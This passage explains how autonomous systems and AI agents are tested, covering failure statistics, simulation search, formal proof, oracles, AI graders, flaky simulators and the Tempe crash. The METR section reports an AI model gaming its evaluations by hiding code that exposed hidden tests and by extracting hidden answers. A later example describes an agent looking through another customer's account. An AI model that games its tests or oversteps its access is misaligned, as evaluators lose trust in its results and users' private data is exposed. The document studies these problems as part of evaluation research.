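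Deaths on the road are rare in this sense. The American rate is roughly one death per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is lower than that. This would take five and a half years for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day. If one person died along the way, the fleet would have to drive about 474 million miles in total.

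Showing that the fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose its true death rate is 20% lower. Over 6.8 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 68 deaths and the fleet about 54. A count that averages 68 drops to 54 or below by luck about one time in 20, so at roughly this mileage the fleet has an even chance of passing a 95% test. The same 1,000 cars would need 124 years to drive that far.

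Safety researchers therefore compare events that happen more often, such as crashes that injure somebody or set off an airbag. Suppose human drivers had one such crash per million miles, and a fleet had 50 in 100 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 100 over that distance, and luck could hardly explain the difference. But even if nobody died in those 100 million miles, the record would only rule out a death rate above three per 100 million miles, or three times the human one. We can thus have strong evidence about a fleet's injury rate and very little about its death rate. To infer one from the other, we have to assume that whatever prevents ordinary crashes prevents fatal ones in the same proportion. That assumption would be wrong for a car that is excellent at junctions but occasionally fails to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway.

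A fair comparison also uses human crashes of the same severity, on the same kinds of road and in the same weather. Drivers do not report every minor crash to the police, while a driverless car records nearly all of its own, which makes the fleet look worse than it is. Comparing the fleet with all human driving makes it look safer than it is if it stays off country roads, where deaths per mile are high, and less safe if it stays off motorways, which are the safest roads per mile.

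### When the miles stop counting

The grid robot's failure rate depends on the operational profile, the mix of situations in real use. Seven of the 23 positions for a single box keep the robot from its charger, so a tester who picks positions at random will see it fail about 30% of the time. The same robot never fails in a household that keeps its box in the middle of the room, but always fails in one that keeps a laundry basket against the right-hand wall.

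Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, conclude that statistical sampling will not work for these systems, because testers are unlikely to know which distributions to sample from, even when no enemy is interfering. This seems right for the military systems they studied, since nobody can randomly sample the conditions of a future war. It is too strong for a taxi company that has driven the same streets for years and recorded what happened there. The company can use its record to help predict next month's conditions on those streets, but the record is much less useful for a different city or the first heavy snow. The cars can also change the conditions they face. If pedestrians learn that driverless cars always stop, they may start to walk out in front of them.

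The formula also requires the trials to be independent. A thousand cars running the same software in the same snowstorm are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment. When one driverless car misjudges black ice, we learn much more about the rest of its fleet than we would learn about other drivers from one person's mistake.

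Sifakis and Harel note in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) that makers of autonomous vehicles can change safety-critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice. But trial results used in the 3/p formula apply only to the software version that was tested. If the fleet of 1,000 cars gets new driving software every month, each version covers about 4.5 million miles. A record with no failures over that distance supports only a failure rate below one in 1.5 million miles, which is some 70 times too weak for a claim about deaths.

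The old motorway miles may well still count if the update only changed how the car parks. But to show that it changed nothing else, the engineers have to argue from the design of the software, because the old miles are not evidence of what the update changed. This is especially hard when the update retrains a neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to scenes unrelated to the reason for the update.

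### Searching for failures in simulation

If failures are too rare to wait for, testers can search for them. Sparrow and colleagues recommend this as an important part of the solution. A simulator is the obvious place to do it, because nobody gets hurt and the tester controls what the pedestrians do.

One such method is adaptive stress testing. A search program chooses events instead of drawing them at random, and learns from each run which choices bring the system closer to a failure. It could be used, for example, to test a car that approaches a pedestrian at the kerb.

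1. The tester connects the driving software to a simulator and decides what can vary at each time step, with a probability for each option. Say the pedestrian carries on as before with probability 0.90, steps off the kerb with probability 0.09, and runs with probability 0.01. The car's sensor misses a reading with probability 0.05.
2. The search program picks an option for every time step, and the simulator plays the scene to its end.
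3. The program scores the run. It adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of everything it picked, so unlikely events lower the score. If there was no collision, it also subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the car and the pedestrian at their closest.
4. It stores the choices as a tree, in which each branch is one option at one time step, along with the average score of the runs that went through it. On the next run, it follows branches that have scored well, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. It then adds a new branch and fills in the remaining steps at random.
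5. After thousands of runs, it lists the collisions with the highest scores, which are the most probable ones it found.

The fourth step is Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers also use in board-game software. The penalty in the third step lets the program learn from near misses. If the pedestrian steps out and the car stops with half a metre to spare, the program will try variations on that scene, for example by adding a missed sensor reading at the same moment.

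Suppose it finds two collisions. In one, the pedestrian has to run at three separate time steps, which has a probability of one in a million. In the other, the pedestrian steps off the kerb once while the sensor misses one reading, which has a probability of 0.0045, or about one in 220. For simplicity, these figures leave out the ordinary events in both runs. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are −13.8 and −5.4, so the second collision ranks higher, and the engineers should look at it first. Random simulation would find the second collision quickly but need about a million runs, on average, to produce the first.

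Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, propose a related method for trains, cars and aircraft. While many simulations run in parallel, software agents would choose inputs that steer the simulations towards parts of the system that earlier tests missed or that matter most for safety.

When a search finds a collision, engineers can study and replay that specific scene, as long as the simulator produces the same result each time. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because its runs were not a random sample of real use and so the 3/p formula does not apply, however many runs there were. The search also needs near misses to guide it. If the driving software crashes whenever it reads one particular number plate, no other plate comes close to causing the failure, and the search is no better than random testing.

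The search's results depend on the simulator as well as the system being tested, and the probabilities in the first step are the tester's estimates. If the simulator treats every floor as reflective, a robot vacuum cleaner will cross every simulated rug, and no search will discover that it stops at a black one. Eder and colleagues point out that developers have to justify why the simulation is a trustworthy replica of the vehicle and its surroundings before a regulator gives credit for simulated tests. Even so, Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only feasible way to assess a whole autonomous system. They add that existing theory relies on exact models and criteria for success, which autonomous systems mostly still lack.

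### Proving that the decisions are right

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a precisely stated requirement in every case that a model covers. In model checking, one form of it, a computer goes through every state the model can reach. For the grid robot, a model checker could go through all 16.8 million rooms and report one where the robot never gets to the charger. But a tool that has to visit each state faces the same rapid growth in their number as the tester did. *Assurance of Agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2010) reviewed the research on agents and found that the verified programs were still "toy" examples, such as a six-line program with three agents.

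The wording of the requirement also matters. Winikoff describes work in which researchers injected faults into a model. They could require either that the system is always *able* to recover or that it always *does* recover, and a system that meets only the first requirement may never recover.

A written proof can avoid going through the states one at a time. Winikoff gives an informal proof for a robot that clears rubbish from a grid. If the robot does not know how much rubbish is in its cell, it looks. If its hands are empty and there is rubbish, it picks up as much as it can carry. When it holds rubbish, it goes to a bin and drops it. Otherwise it moves to a cell it knows to be dirty or, if it knows of none, to one it has not seen. It stops when everything is clean.

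The proof needs a number that measures how much work is left. Let N be the largest amount of rubbish in any cell. Each cell the robot has seen counts for the rubbish in it, each unseen cell counts for N + 1, and the rubbish in the robot's hands counts for half. Now go through the four actions:

- Looking at a cell replaces N + 1 with N or less, so the number falls.
- Picking up rubbish removes its full amount from the cell and adds half of it to the robot's hands, so the number falls.
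- Dropping rubbish in a bin removes that half, so the number falls again.
- Moving leaves the number unchanged, but the robot never moves twice in a row, because it only goes to places where it has something else to do.

For example, four units in a cell count for 4, then for 2 while the robot carries them, and then for 0. The number can only fall in steps of at least a half, so it must eventually reach zero, and it is zero exactly when the grid is clean and the robot is carrying nothing.

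This covers every grid size and every distribution of rubbish in less than a page, which no amount of testing could do. But in the model, every move succeeds, the sensor is always right, and nobody drops more rubbish. The robot has no battery, although Winikoff mentions fuel as a possible extension. The formal definition even allows a grid without any bins, where the robot would pick up its first load and then have no applicable plan. A tester who ran the robot in a real kitchen would discover most of these problems within an hour.

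Eder and colleagues show how engineers could combine proof with testing to check the controller of an autonomous freight train. Every tenth of a second, the controller reads position estimates, the point up to which the train has permission to travel, and the output of an obstacle detector. It then sends the engine a command to accelerate, coast or brake. The engineers first group the inputs that the controller should treat alike. They then reduce its design to a machine with finitely many states, and generate sequences of inputs that would expose any faulty machine up to a chosen size. Finally, they pick actual speeds and positions to represent each group.

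The result is a "complete" test suite, one that every correct program passes and every faulty program fails somewhere. Moore's result doesn't apply here because the engineers set a limit on the number of states, and they can check that limit against the source code instead of guessing it. Each extra state the tests must allow for multiplies the size of the suite by roughly the number of input groups, so with ten groups, six extra states make it about a million times larger. Eder and colleagues therefore recommend complete suites for single software modules, and simulation plus trials on the real vehicle for the rest. Their position paper argues for the method but does not report results from a working railway.

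The train could still crash even if its controller passed every test in the suite. The controller brakes whenever the obstacle detector reports an obstacle. If the detector misses a fallen tree, the controller accelerates towards it, exactly as its specification requires. The controller also calculates when to brake from an assumed deceleration of 1 metre per second every second. At that rate, the train needs 242 metres to stop from its top speed of 22 metres per second. If wet leaves on the rails halve the braking force, it needs 484 metres, but the program is still correct in the sense that the engineers proved.

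The same limit applies when engineers verify the part of a car that makes decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a car that breaks the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored from one that speeds because this seems the best way to avoid an accident. A proof could establish that the software never selects a speed above the stored limit except in an emergency, but not that the camera read the sign correctly. For some cars, even the software's choice of speed could not be verified this way. Sifakis and Harel note that no rigorous validation techniques exist for systems in which machine learning does everything from the camera image to the steering command, and such a car may have no separate decision-making part to verify. Partly for this reason, they recommend hybrid designs, in which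 learned components handle tasks such as perception and engineers build the decision-making from explicit models.

Sparrow and colleagues suggest that developers build an argument for dependability from all the evidence they have, including analysis, simulation and trials. As a precedent, they cite weapons that contain explosives, which the US military fields after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million, or even one in ten million. No test programme could confirm such figures directly. But engineers understand the physics of explosives far better than the behaviour of cyclists. An argument about a driverless car has to include assumptions about cyclists, sensors and brakes that might prove false in service. A run-time monitor, a program that checks the system while it operates, can test some of these assumptions. For example, it could compare the train's actual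 braking with the assumed 1 metre per second every second, although somebody would first have to decide how large a difference counts as wrong.

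## How can a tester tell that a behaviour is wrong?

Engineers can calculate how much braking the freight train can safely lose. A train travelling at v metres per second with a deceleration of a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. If the train is expected to need 242 metres and the controller starts braking 60 metres earlier than that, the train has 302 metres to stop. This is enough if it decelerates at 0.8 m/s² or more, so the monitor should raise an alarm when the deceleration falls below that figure.

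The calculation is possible because there is a clear requirement that the train must stop before it reaches the obstacle. Formal verification needs a clear requirement too. But people also want a driverless car to drive considerately, which is harder to define. Suppose the car stops to let another driver out of a side street. This is polite on an empty road, but less so if a dozen cars behind have to brake. If the other driver pulls out and hits a cyclist who was hidden by the stopped car, stopping has helped to cause an accident. The car does the same thing each time, so a tester can judge it only from the situation and what happens next. Even then, sensible testers may disagree, and driving on might have been just as acceptable.

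### Programs without an oracle

Testers faced this difficulty long before driverless cars. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, Weyuker (1982) questioned the assumption that a tester can always find out whether an output is correct. A program is non-testable if there is no oracle, meaning a way to check its output, or if using one would take too much effort. Suppose a program finds the shortest delivery route through 1,000 towns. Anyone can check that the route visits every town, but checking that no shorter route exists may be as hard as finding the shortest one. A shortest route does exist, though, whereas considerate driving may have no single right answer.

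Testers therefore have to use oracles that are sometimes wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names the two possible mistakes. A miss is when the tester believes a faulty run has passed, and a false alarm is when the tester believes a good run has failed. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the same mistakes by comparison with an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that rejects every run is sound and one that accepts every run is complete, but neither is useful. In general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

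Research has concentrated on the easier cases. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with programs that have a formal specification, and only 56 dealt with what to do when no automatic oracle is available.

### Is cheating a success or a failure?

The choice of oracle can change a result more than any property of the system does. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers usually run the agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks. They then fit a curve relating the agent's chance of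 success to the time a human expert would need, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

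| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An example shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose that in six runs of a long task, an agent succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if we leave out the cheating runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, leaving them out removes the task altogether. This happened to METR with several of its long tasks, which matter most for placing the upper end of the curve.

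METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That suits a company that wants its software repaired, because a cheating agent delivers nothing useful. But it may understate what the model can do, since an agent that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have done the work. The score also depends on detecting the cheating, because a cheat that nobody flags counts as a success. METR's staff look for cheating by hand and with language models and keyword searches, and several people check the flagged runs.

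METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its best competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

### Tests that reject correct answers

METR at least knew that its scores were in doubt. For a year and a half, AI companies compared their models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem consists of a bug report or feature request, the project's code at the time, and tests based on the change that the developers eventually made. The model gets the report or request and the code, but not the tests. It solves the problem only if its change passes all the tests.

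In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of the problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details that a correct solution does not need. One problem concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. According to the report, the diagrams should show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The project's developers added a function called `get_annotation` in their solution, and the test file begins by importing a function with that name, which the report does not mention. A model that fixes the diagrams but gives its function another name will fail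 with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

In another 26 problems, the tests were too broad. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs in one change, and the tests check all three fixes although the benchmark describes only one of the bugs. The other seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which a strong model often failed, and not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, left only about 95 unsolved. Flawed tests may therefore account for many of the remaining failures.

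A model can also pass such tests because its training data included information from the real solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation. Some of the tests had the opposite flaw and checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. Human reviewers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The figure was 4.1% in a review by AI agents in which a researcher made the final judgment. OpenAI has an interest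 in blaming its models' failures on the tests, but anyone can check some of the evidence, such as the line that imports `get_annotation`.

### Comparing two runs

When nobody can state the right output for a run, a tester can still compare that run with another. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) gives the example of an online shop. Nobody can easily check that a search has found every matching product, but if limiting the same search to one region adds new products to the results, something is wrong.

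They tried the method on simulated drones. In one test, a drone flew past obstacles between two platforms 100 metres apart and back. To pass, it had to make at least one avoidance manoeuvre each way. They had first planned to require the same number in both directions, but dropped this because a drone may have good reason to take a different route back. The drone typically made about 12 manoeuvres on the way out and six on the way back. In one run, it flew 190 metres in 252 seconds going out and 127 metres in 76 seconds coming back, and it passed.

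In a stricter test, two drones flew separate paths without obstacles, and each had to take the same time in both directions, to within three seconds. It failed once, when a drone was slow to detect that it had arrived and the times differed by about seven seconds. The researchers attributed the delay to an overloaded system and widened the tolerance to ten seconds, and the test never failed again. They may have been right about the cause, but a drone that hovers for nine seconds because of a fault would now pass too.

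The study did find real problems. The drones zigzagged around obstacles, sometimes landed because they wrongly registered that they had reached a waypoint, and twice touched a fire truck. When two drones headed for the same target, they sometimes kept dodging in the same direction. One such run took over 13 minutes, while most took one to three. But the automatic test had passed runs with zigzags, and the researchers noticed the zigzags in the logs. The results are better evidence for running varied pairs of tests and looking closely at the runs than for relying on the automatic verdict.

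Researchers have written similar relations for driving. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11. One is that a car should slow down when day changes to night, and another is that a car avoiding an obstacle should steer the same way when the tester adds other road users. The second gives a false alarm if the new road user is a cyclist in the gap the car was heading for. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive relations from traffic rules, and three experts rated whether each relation matched its rule. Their ratings are a useful check, but a relation can match its rule and still lack an exception that every driver knows.

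If a tester makes a simple change to a recorded street scene, such as adding a car, the perception software should report everything it reported before, plus the new car. But *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) warns that requiring an exact match produces many false alarms, because the detected positions shift slightly.

Metamorphic testing is good at catching inconsistent behaviour, but it misses mistakes that a system makes consistently. Suppose we turn the grid robot's room by 90 degrees, along with the box, the charger and the robot. The robot's path should turn by 90 degrees too. It does, so the robot passes the test even though it doesn't reach its charger in either room.

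### Conditions that must always hold

An invariant is a condition that should be true at every moment of every run. A run-time monitor can check it without an expected output or a second run. For the drones, one invariant might be that they never land more than half a metre from a waypoint, and a monitor checking this would have caught the false landings at once.

However, a monitor can miss errors if its information is incomplete. The drone touched the fire truck because its laser scanner senses only a single flat slice of its surroundings, and a folded ladder on the roof made the truck taller in the middle. A monitor that checked the distance to obstacles with the same scanner could have missed the contact for the same reason. In a simulator, the monitor can use the true positions of the drone and the truck instead, but a real drone would need another sensor.

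Monitors also have trouble checking that something eventually happens. The two drones that dodged each other for 13 minutes never collided, so they broke no rule about distance. A five-minute time limit would have caught them, but it would also have raised an alarm for a drone slowed by a strong headwind. With AI agents, it is often hard to think of the rule beforehand. A monitor that tracks which files an agent opens can catch it reading the answers to a test, but only if somebody has listed those files as forbidden.

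### Human judges

People can object to things that nobody thought to forbid. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their open-source projects accept, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which the tests did not measure. Others broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, which are faults the tests should have caught.

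The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also reviewed 47 solutions by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides a model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% scores 50%. Some of the rejected human solutions may have deserved rejection, but such a low figure suggests that a single maintainer's verdict depends partly on personal judgment. Still, the maintainers rated about 85% of the 47 solutions as at least 80% of the way to a change they would accept.

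METR also had maintainers review 31 solutions, to 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and they found valid solutions to only one of the problems. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and because a problem can have an unfair test even when a particular solution to it deserved to fail.

### AI graders

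Human reviewers are expensive, especially when an agent takes hundreds of steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, notes that each run depends on the path the agent took, while the usual check covers only the final state of the computer. An agent that books the right flight after deleting the user's calendar could pass this check. Many researchers therefore have a language model read the record of the run and grade it.

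Several studies have found that these AI judges agree closely with people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with human judgments on about 96% of 941 decisions. Two graders who both pass most things will often agree by chance, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *SkillForgeBench* it was about 0.90, which implies about 64% agreement by chance. The judge's verdicts differed from the human judgments about as often as they differed between its own two runs. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.85 between its judge and human experts, compared with 0.87 among the experts themselves. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 when the judge had notes on what the agent should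 achieve.

In all three studies, the judges worked from written criteria. The results are good evidence that a language model can apply a written standard, but they don't show whether the standard was right. Judges also do worse when the criterion is broad. Those in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) agreed strongly with people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because this meant keeping track of everything it did across a long log.

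Test results also depend on which judge is used. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 128 runs of a phone agent. The main judge wrongly passed 79 criteria and wrongly failed 69, so its mistakes nearly cancelled out in the average. A second judge wrongly passed 188 and gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

A judge can also be very consistent without being accurate. One that passed every run, for example, would agree with itself 100% of the time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that on tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, AI judges agreed with themselves 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The judges were not necessarily wrong, because the benchmark's scoring may be at fault. The paper cites AgentRewardBench (2025), which found that rule-based scoring reported fewer successes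 than human experts did across 1,302 runs of web agents.

It also cites Mohammadi (2026), who found that when an agent's final answer was correct, AI judges detected only 45% of the defects in the steps that led to it. Checking the answer would not reveal these defects either. For instance, if a customer-service agent looks through another customer's account before paying the right refund, the customer who receives it has no reason to complain, and the judge may well pass the run.

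## Why are failures hard to reproduce and to trace to a cause?

If a tester does notice that the customer-service agent looked through the wrong customer's account, someone then has to debug the agent. The payroll developer reproduced the failure, narrowed down the conditions, found the bad line and repaired it. Each of those steps is harder with an autonomous system. The payroll program calculates $160 from the nurse's clock times every time, but an agent that receives the same complaint again may go straight to the right account.

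### Why reruns differ

Physical machines never start from quite the same conditions twice. Camera images contain random noise, wheels slip by different amounts, and the traffic around a car changes from day to day. Timing would vary even if the scene were identical. A self-driving car's software consists of modules that run at the same time and send each other messages, and the module that plans the route uses whatever messages have arrived when it starts. If the computer is busy for a few milliseconds, a message may arrive too late, and the planner will use a cyclist's previous position.

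Text generated by language models is usually random by design. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice the text often differs.

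One reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued that the order varies mainly because the load on the servers changes (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many engineers had assumed that it varied because the many processors on a chip finish at unpredictable times. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how it splits up the sums. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can decide which one a language model produces, and everything it produces afterwards depends on that choice.

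An agent may therefore act differently because other users sent more requests at the same moment. A developer who saves every prompt will have no record of those requests. The lab published code to address the problem, but customers of a commercial service cannot install it on the provider's machines.

Small differences matter more in long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of departing from the original run, a rerun follows the same path 82% of the time over 20 steps and 13% of the time over 200. Many departures are harmless, such as opening the same two files in a different order.

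### Simulators that give different verdicts

A simulator should avoid most of this, because the tester controls the weather, the traffic and the noise. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, distinguishes the randomness that a simulator includes on purpose from unintended randomness. Testers can repeat the intended kind by fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The unintended kind is harder to control and can make a test flaky, meaning that its outcome changes between runs even though the test and the software have not changed.

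Researchers ran 220 short scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, with the same driving software throughout. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6%), the number of safety violations varied from run to run. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, the number varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The MetaDrive tests used different scenarios and driving software, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to the simulators alone.

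Osikowicz and colleagues also compared traces, the time-ordered records of what the driving software sensed and did, to find where repeated runs first diverged. Runs diverged in all 220 CARLA scenarios, and in 217 they did so within the first three observations, or about a tenth of a second of simulated time, when the car had barely moved. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from how the simulator sets up the scene. In one motorway scenario, a small difference in another car's path determined whether it cut in ahead of the tested car or from behind. One run ended in a severe collision that stopped the test, and another in a lighter collision from which the car recovered.

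That scenario counts as flaky even though the car crashed both times, so 43.6% is not the share of tests that switch between pass and fail. But a rare outcome may not show up in ten runs. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs has about a 60% chance of being missed. CARLA's collision detector also has a known defect, so in some cases the verdict may have changed even though the car did much the same thing.

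In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Eight test generators had produced 6,158 scenarios, 658 of which ended in a collision. The researchers reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine. In one scene, the car sometimes turned left from a lane meant for traffic going straight and cut off another car waiting at the lights. In 16 of 20 runs, it stopped well behind the other car instead.

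Researchers sometimes discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and left them out of its dataset. This makes sense for a dataset that needs clear labels, but a company that did the same with the Apollo scenarios would discard 187 of the 658 collisions, including the illegal left turn.

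*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in more than one simulator and prioritizing tests that have the same outcome in all of them. It applies this to three lane-keeping systems and three simulators. If a test fails in every simulator, that is good evidence that the failure is not a quirk of one simulator, but weaker evidence that it would happen in the real world, because the simulators may share a mistake, such as treating every floor as reflective.

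### Narrowing down an intermittent failure

Delta debugging automates the payroll developer's method of changing one thing at a time. A program removes part of the input that caused the failure and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the program keeps the smaller input and removes something else, until only the parts needed to cause the failure are left.

This assumes that one run is enough to tell whether the failure has gone. Suppose the illegal left turn happens in 20% of runs. A developer removes a parked van from the scene, and the next run is clean. That run would be clean 80% of the time even if the van were irrelevant. The developer needs 14 clean runs in a row before the chance of being misled drops below 5%, since 0.8^14 is about 0.044. Checking 20 objects this way could take 280 runs. If all 20 are irrelevant, there is still a 59% chance that at least one will seem to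 matter.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) develops techniques for this situation. Its two test systems are a dispatching system whose runs vary because its algorithm makes random choices, and a mobile robot whose runs vary because of the computing infrastructure.

The same arithmetic applies after a repair, so a fix for the illegal left turn would also need 14 clean runs.

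### The crash in Tempe

Even when engineers know exactly what happened, they may not agree on the cause. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had almost all the data an engineer would want for debugging, including sensor data, the software's classifications and plans, and video of the road and the operator in the driver's seat. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds in detail.

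The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a likely goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It could predict that somebody would cross the road outside a crossing only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

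| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
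| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently without need. The pause was meant to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over, but no alarm sounded during it to warn the operator. When the pause ended, braking within the software's limits could not prevent the collision. Uber had designed the software only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually in such cases.

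The operator had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the impact. She took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Which part was faulty?

The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph (about 20 metres per second) needs roughly 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. By then, the software had been tracking the woman for three and a half seconds but still predicted that she would stay in the next lane.

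The one-second pause looks like an obvious fault. However, if the car had braked as hard as its limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before the impact, this would have taken only about 8 mph more off its speed. It would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph. Other changes would probably have made a larger difference:

| Change | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Keep her earlier positions and allow for people who cross anywhere | Uber's simulation of its later software, which included both changes, braked more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash |
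| Leave on the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car | Volvo's simulation avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of her walk, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three |
| Have an operator who watches the road | NTSB found that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity |

The simulations are not independent evidence, since each company tested its own product. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. When Volvo's system would have started to brake, the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed NTSB gives for the system's pedestrian function. Uber's later software combined several changes, so its simulation cannot show which of them was enough.

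The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the woman's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's weak supervision. A programmer could reasonably blame the lost tracking history, which prevented the software from predicting the path of somebody it had detected in good time. A safety manager might blame Uber's decision, a few months earlier, to put one operator in each car instead of two.

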